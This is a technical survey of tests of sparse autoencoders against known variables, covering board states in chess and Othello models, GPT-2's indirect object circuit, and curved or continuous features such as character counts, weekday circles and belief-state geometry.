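| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Elsewhere, the paper lists the best chess scores as 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, without explaining the difference.

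The near-zero reconstruction scores for untrained networks show that the SAEs' success depends on what the networks learned, but not that SAE training found the right directions. Testing whether it did would require a control that uses a random dictionary on a trained network, like Korznikov and colleagues' frozen baselines.

Low scores on untrained networks also depend on careful scoring. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues ignored chess pieces on their starting squares, because knowing that a token comes early in the text is enough to guess where most of them are. An SAE on ChessGPT's first layer scored 0.01 on reconstruction with those pieces ignored and 0.52 with them included, although that layer contains very little information about the board.

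The strategic properties show the same problem. The scores below are for board reconstruction, except that the probe scores are ordinary F1.

| Property of the player to move | Probe, trained network | SAE, trained network | SAE, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| May still castle | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
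| Has a pinned piece | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The queen score of 0.97 is weak evidence because the untrained network scores nearly the same, probably by using the move number. The check score is weaker evidence than it looks because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign. The score for en passant, a pawn capture that is legal for only one move, is more convincing because nothing in the notation marks the capture as available. Even the probes do poorly on pins and forks, so part of the failure may lie with the model.

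*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) points out a further problem with coverage in Othello. The scoring code divides by 192 properties but never scores the 64 for empty squares, so the maximum is 0.667. If the 2024 figures came from the same calculation, the trained network's 0.52 is an average of 0.78 over the scored properties, and the untrained network's 0.27 is about 0.41. A latent that was always on would do about as well as the untrained network. About half the squares are occupied on average over a game, so each scored property holds about a quarter of the time, and the latent would have a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.4. The probes' 0.99 is above the maximum, so it must come from a different calculation.

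Karvonen, Wright and colleagues interpret the gap between SAEs and probes as a sign that SAEs don't capture all of the model's information. The coverage gap does show that single latents match squares poorly. But the reconstruction score uses a crude rule that ignores even latents with 90% precision, and any information that only a combination of latents reveals. ChessGPT's reconstruction score of 0.85 is therefore a lower bound on how well the SAE's code determines the board.

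SAEs with 8,192 latents scored higher than those with 4,096 on both coverage and board reconstruction. The usual measures, L0 and how well the model predicted moves from the SAE's reconstruction, showed no improvement.

### A probe on the whole code

Davis and colleagues probed all the latents together, using an SAE with 12,288 latents for each of their chess model's 12 layers. At layer 6, a probe on the activation had an F1 of 0.94 and a probe on the latents had 0.76. A probe on the model's input vectors, before any layer had processed them, had 0.73. So the SAE lost most of the information about the board that the first six layers had computed, at least as measured by linear probes. The best F1 for the latents was 0.88, at layer 10, compared with 0.93 for the activation.

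The usual measures showed little sign of this problem. Averaged over the layers, the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the activations, and substituting them for the activations preserved about 95% of the model's performance by the standard loss measure.

These SAEs were unusually sparse, though, with an average L0 of 10 to 20 depending on the layer. A chess game starts with 32 pieces, so there were usually fewer active latents than pieces on the board. The loss may therefore be due more to the low L0 than to a limitation of SAEs in general.

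The SAEs were also worse than ordinary probes for controlling the model. Davis and colleagues tried to delete a piece from the model's internal representation of the board, then checked whether the model's next move was legal on the edited board. This succeeded 88% of the time with directions from ordinary probes and 41% of the time with directions derived from SAE latents.

### Mine and theirs

An SAE can also fail a test because the researcher describes the variable in the wrong terms. Li and colleagues labelled Othello squares as black, white or empty, and needed nonlinear probes to read them. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work if the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) reports that linear probes on a 6×6 board reached 98.0% accuracy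 with the "mine" and "theirs" labels and 75.5% with black and white.

A white disc is "mine" on white's turns and "theirs" on black's. Working out a disc's colour therefore requires combining whose turn it is with whether the disc is "mine" or "theirs", which a linear probe can't do from the separate directions of those two variables.

An auditor who uses the wrong labels could miss a perfect latent. Suppose a latent is on exactly when "my" disc is on d3, and the auditor compares it with "white disc on d3" across both players' turns. If the colours are equally common, the disc is white in half the cases where the latent is on, and the latent is on in half the cases where the disc is white. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 0.5.

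Karvonen, Wright and colleagues avoided this by using relative labels for Othello and only positions with white to move for chess. They also found a latent that activated for a knight on e2 or e7. They suggest that it represents an opponent's knight one step in front of the opponent's back row, which is e2 when black is to move and e7 when white is to move.

Even with relative labels, single squares may be the wrong unit to test. In an earlier test, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024, *Research report*) trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on their own Othello model. Of the 180 square properties that probes could read, only 9 had a latent that classified them with an AUC above 0.9, and all 9 were about whether a square was empty. Using earlier layers and separate encoder and decoder weights raised the count to 33. Their model was less accurate than the original Othello model, and 5% of its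 moves were illegal.

One commenter objected that "you don't get to pick the ontology". The commenter argued that a sparsity penalty favours latents for combinations of squares, so several latents together should identify a square that none identifies alone. The later Othello results fit this prediction, since reconstruction reached 0.95 while coverage stayed well below the probes' level. Huben replied that the mismatch was the point of the test, because an SAE can produce many interpretable latents and still miss the variables that a person would look for. Both are right, because the code may contain the information about a square even though a person can't find it by looking for a single latent.

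Zhang ran the test in reverse, starting from each latent and searching for a rule to describe it, built from about 700 yes/no facts about the game. In the first layer, 35.8% of the analysed latents had a rule with an F1 above 0.99, but in the sixth only 6.8% did. Replacing the activations with the reconstructions barely changed how often the model's moves were legal, so Zhang attributes the unexplained latents to the network rather than to poor SAE training. That doesn't follow, because an SAE can preserve the model's moves without its latents matching the network's features. In the last layer, an average of 256 latents were active for each 128-dimensional activation, so the code was hardly sparse.

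Scoring features against a list of pieces and squares also gives no credit for concepts missing from the list. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (Zhang, Du, Hong and Imran, 2025), for example, reports latents for the stability of Othello discs. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a chess model with a separate token for each square. Some of the model's learned features were hard to interpret from whole positions but became clear once the researchers could see which squares activated them.

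### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best scores have hardly changed since 2024. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on OthelloGPT, each with 8,192 latents and an L0 of about 184 to 260. Reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, which shows that SAEs with similar L0 aren't always equally complete. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues had already released five of the eight SAEs, so the comparison partly remeasures old ones. In Cao and colleagues' wider search over training settings, coverage peaked near 0.5, out of a possible 0.667.

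Matryoshka SAEs, which had the best features on SynthSAEBench when the dictionary was narrow, have no clear advantage here. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that they matched other designs on both measures up to an L0 of 150 and did somewhat worse above that. This is possibly because features such as "knight on f3" and "bishop on g4" are not special cases of each other, so nested training has less absorption to prevent.

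Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, changed the chess model instead of the SAE. The individual neurons of a model with wider layers had a coverage of 0.53, compared with 0.45 for an SAE on a narrower model, at a similar total number of parameters. Their design, which activates only a few neurons at a time, scored 0.43 on coverage and 0.84 on reconstruction. Changing the model doesn't help audit an existing one, but the neuron scores provide a baseline for SAEs. The neurons of an ordinary chess model scored 0.36 on coverage and 0.61 on reconstruction without an SAE, so an SAE's improvement over the neurons is much smaller than its improvement over an untrained network.

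## Names and positions in GPT-2's indirect object task

For chess and Othello, researchers chose pieces and squares as the known variables because people describe a board that way. For the indirect object task, the known variables are ones that earlier work had already traced through a model's computation. The model reads an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and has to predict the next word. The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object.

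Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, does this. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. They traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. In simplified form, the heads work in three steps:

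1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the last token, where it tells the name mover heads to ignore "John".
3. The name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Three variables describe the information these heads need. IO is the indirect object (Mary), S is the repeated subject (John), and Pos indicates which of the two comes first.

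### A dictionary built from labels

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used the three variables to build a dictionary by hand, then used it as a ceiling for SAEs. Each value of each variable gets one vector, which is a difference of averages:

u(IO = Mary) = (average activation when IO is Mary) − (average activation over all prompts)

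The reconstruction adds three such vectors to the overall average:

X̂ = average + u(IO) + u(S) + u(Pos)

Makelov and colleagues used 20,000 prompts to build a separate dictionary for each kind of activation in each head. Each dictionary has 434 vectors: one for each of the 216 names as indirect object, one for each name as subject, and one for each of the two name orders. Three of these vectors are active on any prompt. To change the indirect object from Mary to Mike, they subtract u(IO = Mary) from the activation and add u(IO = Mike).

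Simple averages work because the prompts combine names and positions independently. If Mary usually appeared with John, the vector for Mary would also contain part of the vector for John. Makelov and colleagues recommend least-squares regression for such cases. Including an irrelevant variable does little harm, because when a linear probe can't read a variable from the activation at all, that variable's vectors shrink to zero as the number of prompts grows.

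### Three tests

The first test measures approximation in two ways. For sufficiency, the researchers replace the activations in a group of heads with their reconstructions and measure how much of the logit difference survives. The logit difference is the model's score for IO minus its score for S, and averages 3.3 on these prompts. For necessity, they keep only the average activation and the reconstruction error E. If the error contains nothing the task needs, this should do as much damage as keeping the average alone:

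necessity = 1 − |D(average + E) − D(average)| / |D(original) − D(average)|

D is the mean logit difference after each replacement. Suppose it is 3.3 originally, 0.3 with the average alone, and 0.9 with the average plus the error. The error then restores 0.6 of the lost 3.0, so necessity is 0.8. Unlike a probe on the error, this measure shows whether the model can use what the SAE left out.

The second test measures control. The researchers edit a variable, then check whether the model predicts the same next word as when they insert the activation from a prompt that has the new value. An SAE may not represent Mary with a single latent, so the test allows different latents on each prompt. A greedy search picks a few latents to remove and a few to add, to bring the activation as close as possible to the target. The main comparison allows two changes in total, the same number as the supervised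 edit.

Allowing even two changes can make the test too lenient, because an SAE with a separate latent for each of the roughly 93,000 combinations of IO, S and Pos could pass by replacing the whole reconstruction. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction came from the latents that the edit removed.

The third test checks whether latents have understandable labels that fit their causal role. The researchers compare each latent with descriptions such as "IO is Mary" or "S is John and comes first", and with groups of names, and use the description with the highest F1 as its label. They then repeat the edits, choosing latents by their labels.

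The supervised dictionary did well on approximation, and its vectors have perfect labels by construction. In the first version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) reported that its edits agreed with the inserted activations more than 80% of the time. The dictionary also showed that one name mover head, in the eleventh layer, suppresses attention to both names and relies on Pos to tell them apart, which Wang and colleagues hadn't reported.

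### How close SAEs came

Makelov and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on two kinds of data. They trained the task SAEs, which had 1,024 latents, only on prompts from the task, and the general SAEs, which had 8,192 latents, on 250 million activations from web text.

The task SAEs approximated the activations well but were much worse than the supervised dictionary at control. So the SAEs preserved the model's answer without separating the variables behind it. The general SAEs did worse than the task SAEs at both approximation and control. Makelov and colleagues often had to change 32 or more latents to get a clear effect, and some of these edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction.

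As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained task SAEs with the dictionary frozen at random directions. These were much worse at editing than ordinary task SAEs, so the test can distinguish a learned dictionary from a random one, which Korznikov and colleagues' causal editing scores often could not. But the random dictionaries did about as well as the general SAEs, perhaps partly because the general SAEs were poorly trained. Between 20% and 90% of the general SAEs' latents were dead, depending on the head, and Makelov and colleagues hadn't tuned the SAEs thoroughly.

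Better training changed the result for task SAEs. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, a June 2024 follow-up post by the same researchers, improved the training schedule and added two designs: gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how large its value is, and TopK SAEs with three active latents. With two changes per edit, both designs came close to the supervised dictionary. Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, called the SAEs "on par", and the 2025 paper calls gated and TopK SAEs "competitive".

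This shows that SAE training can find directions that control a known computation. It is weaker evidence about SAEs used to look for unknown variables:

- The successful SAEs saw nothing but the task, and the TopK budget of three came from knowing that three variables matter.
- For the L1 and gated SAEs, the researchers picked the penalty and, at first, the training checkpoint that brought edited activations closest to the target. An auditor can't do this without knowing the variable.
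- The search for latents also had access to the target activation. Choosing latents by their labels instead lowered performance.
- The comparison left out S, because the model's answer often stays the same when S changes.

In one of two smaller experiments that extend the method, GPT-2 reads a sentence that gives the year a war or similar event began and has to continue it with a later year. Exchanging two latents of task SAEs gave the same prediction as inserting the target activation 90% of the time, compared with 38% for no edit.

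The other is the closest test of TopK SAEs trained on general data. It used a four-layer model trained on children's stories, with prompts about a child who loves an animal and a sport and so "really loved both". Inserting an activation from a prompt with a different animal made the model rank the new animal above the other five 77.1% of the time. The supervised edit achieved 73%. SAEs with 32 or 64 active latents fell short of that even when eight latents were changed. Eight is at most a quarter of the active latents, so a larger edit might have worked, but the SAEs didn't isolate the animal as neatly as the supervised dictionary did.

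### Occlusion: a strong variable hides a weaker one

Makelov and colleagues found a more specific failure when they studied the query of the name mover head that suppresses both names. The query is the vector that determines which earlier tokens the head attends to. It contains both IO and S, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5, so both affect the model's output.

L1 SAEs were trained on 100,000 prompts, with a wide range of dictionary sizes and penalties. The table shows the share of names that had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5.

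| L1 penalty | IO, 1,024 latents | IO, 8,192 latents | S, 1,024 latents | S, 8,192 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 81% | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 63% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.04 | 4% | 54% | 0% | 0% |

No setting produced latents for more than a tenth of the S names. Someone inspecting the best of these SAEs would see clear latents for most indirect objects and could easily conclude that the query contains little information about the subject.

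The supervised vectors for S are only slightly shorter than those for IO, but the L1 penalty exaggerates differences in size. The penalty λ shrinks a latent from g to g − λ/2, and the latent then lowers the loss by (g − λ/2)² whenever its feature is on. If λ is 2, a latent for a feature of size 3 lowers the loss by 4, while one for a feature of size 2 lowers it by only 1.

To test whether size causes occlusion, Makelov and colleagues subtracted a growing fraction of the IO vector from each activation. As IO got weaker, the SAEs found fewer IO names and more S names. This is consistent with size causing occlusion, but weakening IO also reduces its interference with S, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of size.

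The paper's toy model isolates the effect of size. Each activation is the sum of one vector from a strong set and one from a weak set, all pointing in random directions, with average lengths matched to those of IO and S. SAEs easily learned a latent for each strong vector but had more trouble with the weak ones. This difference appeared at an F1 threshold of 0.9 and disappeared at lower thresholds. In GPT-2 the gap is very large even at 0.5, so size is probably only part of the cause.

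Counting single latents can't show whether the code as a whole has lost S. But Makelov and colleagues also found that attempts to edit S with the original task SAEs failed in the name mover heads' queries, one of the few places where editing S changes the model's answer enough to test. Occlusion therefore seems to affect control as well as labels. The later comparison left out S, so it doesn't show whether gated or TopK SAEs fix this problem.

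### Over-splitting: one binary variable, many latents

Pos has only two values, but the task SAEs spread it over ten or more latents in the same head's query. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with the same name order, and these sets had little overlap and no apparent meaning. By contrast, the split first-letter latents in Gemma had recognisable labels, such as capital and lowercase L. Training with different random seeds or different data produced similar Pos latents more often than chance, so overfitting doesn't fully explain them.

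The toy explanation uses two clouds of points in 100 dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, where μ has length 2. Every dimension has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A point's position along μ identifies its cloud about 98% of the time. SAEs with only two latents learn one latent per cloud at suitable penalties.

But the average squared length of a point is 104, and the centre contributes only 4 of that. Even if the two latents reproduced everything along μ, an average squared error of 99 would remain. An SAE with more latents can reduce this error by fitting the noise. Makelov and colleagues showed this without training an SAE. They drew 1,000 random points from the same two clouds and used scaled copies of them as the SAE's directions. At every penalty they tried, some scale gave a lower loss than the best two-latent solution. The construction doesn't depend on a training set, so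 more data wouldn't make the two-latent solution optimal.

Each random direction contains either μ or −μ, so its latent is active more often on one cloud. At the largest scale in the search, a typical latent would be active on about 2.8% of its own cloud and 0.35% of the other. As a predictor of its cloud, it would have nearly 90% precision but an F1 of only about 0.05. This pattern closely resembles that of the Pos latents in GPT-2.

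Over-splitting is a milder problem than occlusion because the variable is still in the code. Edits to Pos with the better task SAEs worked well when the search chose latents separately for each prompt. Makelov and colleagues also note that a single Pos latent may not belong to the sparsest description of the activation. However, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) located Pos along a single direction using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains directions so that swapping their values between prompts changes the output as a chosen causal model predicts.

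### Is the supervised dictionary the right ceiling?

The method's main strength is that it tests for variables the model has been shown to use, so a variable missing from the SAE is a gap in the explanation of the model's behaviour. A probe, by contrast, can detect a variable that plays no part in the model's answer, and an SAE that drops such a variable may have lost nothing important.

A dictionary can pass all three tests without being the one the model uses. Makelov and colleagues tried an alternative with a separate vector for each name in each position, such as "IO is Mary and comes first". If each of these vectors is the original name vector plus half the Pos vector, the sum over the two names is the same as before. In practice, the two dictionaries gave nearly identical reconstructions. A score based on matching directions would penalise an SAE for learning one dictionary when the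 researcher had chosen the other, which is why the control test doesn't use labels.

A dictionary with vectors for the first, second and third names approximated the activations poorly, even though those names determine IO, S and Pos. A sum of these vectors can't represent whether the third name repeats the first or the second. Changing the third name from John to Mary always changes the sum by the same vector, but it would have to shift Pos in opposite directions depending on whether Mary or John comes first.

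The SAEs seem to have learned a different scheme, in which latents respond to overlapping groups of names. One latent, for example, matched a group of 23 names, including Elijah, Emily and Andrew, with an F1 of 0.86. If a latent matched 23 equally common names perfectly, its F1 for any single name would be 0.08. Several latents with overlapping groups could still identify the name together.

Some gated SAEs matched or exceeded the supervised dictionary's edit accuracy, so the dictionary isn't a strict upper limit. It gives each vector a fixed size, while an SAE can vary the value of a latent. The dictionary's larger drawback is that someone must first work out which variables the model uses. Makelov and colleagues suggest checking a few variables at one location to save effort, but they acknowledge that their tasks are all built from templates. Nobody has a comparable list of variables for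 open-ended behaviour.

### Later supervised ceilings

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applies the same idea to more models and tasks. One variable is whether an addition carries a one. If researchers take this variable's value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, and insert it into 17 + 25, a model that uses the variable should answer 32 instead of 42. DAS, which learns its directions from such examples, performed best, while SAE latents did no better than the model's individual neurons. The SAEs came from public collections for Gemma and Llama models, so this doesn't contradict the result for task SAEs on GPT-2. The benchmark chose the latents using labelled examples, so bad latent labels don't explain their poor performance.

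DAS is no longer the upper bound on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team in a shared task built on the benchmark made significant gains at locating causal variables with nonlinear and low-dimensional projections. An SAE that matches a linear supervised method may therefore still miss all or part of a variable that the model stores in a nonlinear form.

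## Known variables that are curved or continuous

The letters, chess pieces and names in the earlier tests are discrete, so a perfect SAE could have a latent for each value. A count or a temperature varies more smoothly, and a network may need to treat nearby values similarly. Networks often store such a variable along a curve or surface that bends through several dimensions, which researchers call a feature manifold. An SAE can preserve the whole curve even though no single latent represents the variable.

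### Why a number might lie on a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The known variable was the number of characters since the last line break. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve that took six dimensions to cover 95% of their variance. The count therefore doesn't have a single direction of its own, even though a linear probe predicted it with an R² (explained variance) of 0.985.

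On a straight line of limited length, 150 counts would be so close together that the model could hardly distinguish 42 from 43. Giving each count its own dimension would separate them but require 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve rippling through a few dimensions is the best compromise. Cyclic variables also need a curve because, for example, Sunday has to be close to both Saturday and Monday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circles for days and months in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B by grouping SAE latents.

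A dictionary can split a curved variable among several latents, as happened with Claude's character count. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers, with 10 million latents. Ten of these responded to the count, each over its own range, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters. Two or three were active at a time, and the ten together closely reproduced the 150 averages. Someone who found only one of them might label it "about 45 characters into the line", which is accurate but covers only a small part of the variable.

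### A circle cut into eight latents

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained L1 SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. The latents spread out around the circle, each active on one arc, a pattern researchers call tiling.

Suppose a network stores the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has eight latents pointing at midnight, 3 a.m., 6 a.m. and so on, 45° apart. Two neighbouring latents can reproduce any time between them. If the time is an angle φ past the first latent, the values that do so are

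z₁ = sin(45° − φ)/sin 45°

z₂ = sin φ/sin 45°

At 1 p.m., 15° past noon, the noon latent is at 0.71, the 3 p.m. latent is at 0.37, and all the others are at zero.

The noon latent is also 0.71 at 11 a.m., so its value alone can't distinguish the two times. When it is zero, the time could be anything from 3 p.m. to 9 a.m. The best possible guess from this one latent explains only 27% of the variance in the point's position. The eight latents together explain all of it, so the information gap is zero.

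Controlling the time also requires adjusting the latents as a group. Changing 1 p.m. to 2 p.m. requires swapping the values of the noon and 3 p.m. latents. Doubling only the noon latent moves the time from 1 p.m. back to about 12:35 and makes the vector 69% longer, putting it well outside the circle.

Four latents are enough to reproduce a circle, but the L1 penalty is lower with more. With ideal values, the sum of the latents' values averages 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24. With eight or more latents, a real encoder can only approximate the ideal values, because each latent's value would need to peak sharply at its own direction.

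Tiling could also make an SAE less complete for other variables by using up latents that rarer features need. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common manifold used most of an SAE's 100 million latents, so the SAE learned only 3 million features. They don't know whether this happens in real SAEs. When they also varied the points' distance from the centre, just as real features vary in strength, tiling stopped at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle.

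A likely reason is that a latent needs a threshold to respond only to a narrow arc, and no fixed threshold works for points at every distance from the origin. Without a threshold, each latent covers half the circle, and adding latents doesn't reduce the penalty. This limit may not apply to TopK SAEs, in which competition between latents can narrow the arcs at any distance. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU encoders.

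### Do SAEs capture concept manifolds?

In April 2026, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, proposed a definition of capture. Suppose a manifold lies in a space of k dimensions. An SAE captures it with precision ε if some fixed set S of at most k latents satisfies

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold

where the sum runs over the latents in S. The same few latents must therefore work everywhere on the manifold, as a set of coordinate axes would.

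This is too strict for ordinary SAEs. Their latents can't be negative, so two latents can represent only points in the wedge between their directions, and a circle centred on zero needs at least three. Using slightly more than k latents therefore isn't evidence that the SAE has failed.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that three conditions guarantee capture: k latents span the manifold's space, the reconstruction error is small, and every pair of dictionary directions has a cosine below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle. The theorem replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised search for each input's code, and allows negative values in that code. It can't apply to the eight-latent circle, because neighbouring directions there have a cosine of 0.71.

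They distinguish capture from two kinds of tiling. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch and few are active together. In dilution, several overlapping latents cover each patch, and the whole group is much larger than k.

Their synthetic test had 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of points from four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and between 3 and 25 active at once. For each manifold, they picked a few latents and measured how well those alone reproduced its known contribution to the activations. The score was highest with about four active latents and fell with fewer or more. Even at that peak, the SAE can't have fully captured the manifolds, because they average 2.6 dimensions and reproducing four of them exactly would usually take about ten active latents.

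*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports a similar test on 64 straight lines and 64 curved manifolds. The best-matching single latent recovered a feature with an average R² of 0.36. Grouping latents after training raised this to 0.60 when the features were independent, but only to 0.41 when they were correlated. A low score for one latent is partly unavoidable. If a line extends equally in both directions from zero, a latent that can't go negative reproduces at most half of the line's variance. One of four latents on a circle reproduces a quarter of the circle's variance. The weak result on correlated features is more worrying, because an auditor would have to find the groups in real text, where concepts are correlated.

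### Groups of latents in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents. Their known variables included temperature, age, colour, the day of the week and the year, set by prompts such as "They are 40 years old." Explained variance kept rising as they allowed more latents per manifold, even when there were many more latents than the manifold had dimensions. They conclude that these SAEs dilute manifolds instead of capturing them.

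When the variable was the calendar year, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. For temperature, a post from Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, describes one latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and another for extreme heat (*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*). Both labels are reasonable, but a reader could not infer from either that the model represents a whole temperature scale.

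Binary features can also split across latents, as happens with features for a word's first letter. But a single general latent could in principle cover every case of a binary feature, whereas no single latent can represent a position on a circle.

Bhalla and colleagues searched for the groups without labels, using only whether each latent was on or off. They fitted an Ising model, which gives each latent a base rate and each pair a coupling. With the other latents held fixed, two latents with a positive coupling tend to be on together, and two with a negative coupling tend to exclude each other. Couplings within a group should be positive under capture, negative under shattering and mixed under dilution. On Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one they hadn't looked for, which tracked measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

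Comparing the latents' directions worked less well, although this method first revealed the weekday circle. Latents can share a manifold without having similar directions, since those on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. However, this comparison used only three latents from each of three manifolds.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that SAEs can preserve a manifold while spreading it over a group of latents. Their evidence is that the codes of different SAEs arranged the points on a given manifold in much the same way, even though the individual latents disagreed. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the geometry is preserved, though Bhalla and colleagues argue that it does. Most of their SAEs explained 84–89% of the variance, and the unexplained variance could easily include a manifold or part of one. They also didn't compare probes on the latents with probes on the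 activations, so the size of the information gap for these variables is unknown.

Goodfire doesn't consider grouping latents after training the most efficient approach, and newer designs build the groups into the architecture. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces single latents with blocks and limits how many blocks can be active, so representing a whole circle takes no more than one active block. The paper proves that, for a single feature and a wide enough block, the best solution recovers the feature's space. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies a similar idea to vision models.

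### Seven points or a ring?

Fitting a circle through a model's activations for the seven weekdays doesn't prove that the model uses the points in between. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and two other models in *Spokes, not a Ring*. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at a constant speed, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

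Several variables were also tested to see whether they might fill the gaps between days on the circle. Adding a clock time to the prompt moved the activation at most 6.3° around the circle, and prompts such as "very rainy" moved it by a similar amount, while neighbouring days are 44–60° apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step in a separate time-of-day direction changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that were uncertain between two days mostly moved the activation from one day's position towards the centre, rather than around the circle.

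If weekdays are seven separate states, an SAE with one latent per day loses nothing, so those latents shouldn't be counted as fragments of a ring. An auditor should check that intermediate values exist before penalizing an SAE for missing them. Gupta and colleagues warn that weekdays may be a special case because they are already discrete, and that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model uses. The character count is better evidence for a continuous variable, because every count occurs in real text and replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average for another count changed where Claude broke the line.

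### Beliefs that can be calculated exactly

Probabilities are another continuous variable, and researchers can calculate them exactly if they design the source of the text. A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An ideal observer sees only the tokens, and its belief state is the list of probabilities it assigns to the hidden states. When token x arrives, the belief η becomes

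η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

The entry in row i and column j of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying by 1, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to one.

For example, suppose a process repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer starts with a belief of 1/3 in each position and then sees a 1. The process can't have been at the "0" step. It was twice as likely to be at the "1" step, which always emits a 1, as at the random step, which emits a 1 half the time. So the next step is the random one with probability 2/3 and the "0" step with probability 1/3.

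A belief about which of three hidden states a process is in consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. The equivalent shape for any number of states is a simplex. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on the outputs of such processes and used linear regression to predict the exact beliefs from the activations. For a process with three states, this recovered a fractal inside the triangle. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs destroyed the pattern, so it wasn't just an artifact of the regression.

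Another of their processes had 36 possible belief states, many of which predict the same next token. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This geometry was missing from the final layer and appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers. An SAE trained on the final layer would therefore fail to recover these beliefs even if it captured everything in that layer.

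One network can also represent several belief states at once. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues ran five independent processes and gave the model one combined token per step (*Transformers learn factored representations*, 2026). Tracking every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, but the model used about 10, with a separate space for each process. Linear regression recovered all five geometries accurately.

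### Searching for beliefs with an SAE

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, April 2026) tested an SAE method on nearly the same five-process mixture. Levinson trained SAEs with 256 latents, grouped latents whose directions lay close to a shared low-dimensional space, and fitted a simplex to each group's output. A different group matched each process and predicted its true beliefs with an R² of 0.31 to 0.89, averaging 0.61. Regression on the activations did well in Shai and colleagues' five-process experiment, so the SAE or the grouping probably lost some information. But the two models differed, and Levinson doesn't report the regression score for his own model's activations, which is needed to measure the loss.

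He then applied the method to Gemma-2-9B, using a published SAE with 16,384 latents, and found 13 candidate groups. Nobody knows that model's true beliefs, so he needed another way to separate real mixtures from what he calls tiling artefacts. In such an artefact, latents that cover different contexts happen to form a simplex, but the best single latent predicts the model's output as well as the position in the simplex does. For each group, he predicted the probabilities of 50 possible next tokens from the position and, separately, from each latent. The position predicted them significantly better on at least one of two sets of samples for five of the 13 groups, but for none of three groups of randomly chosen latents.

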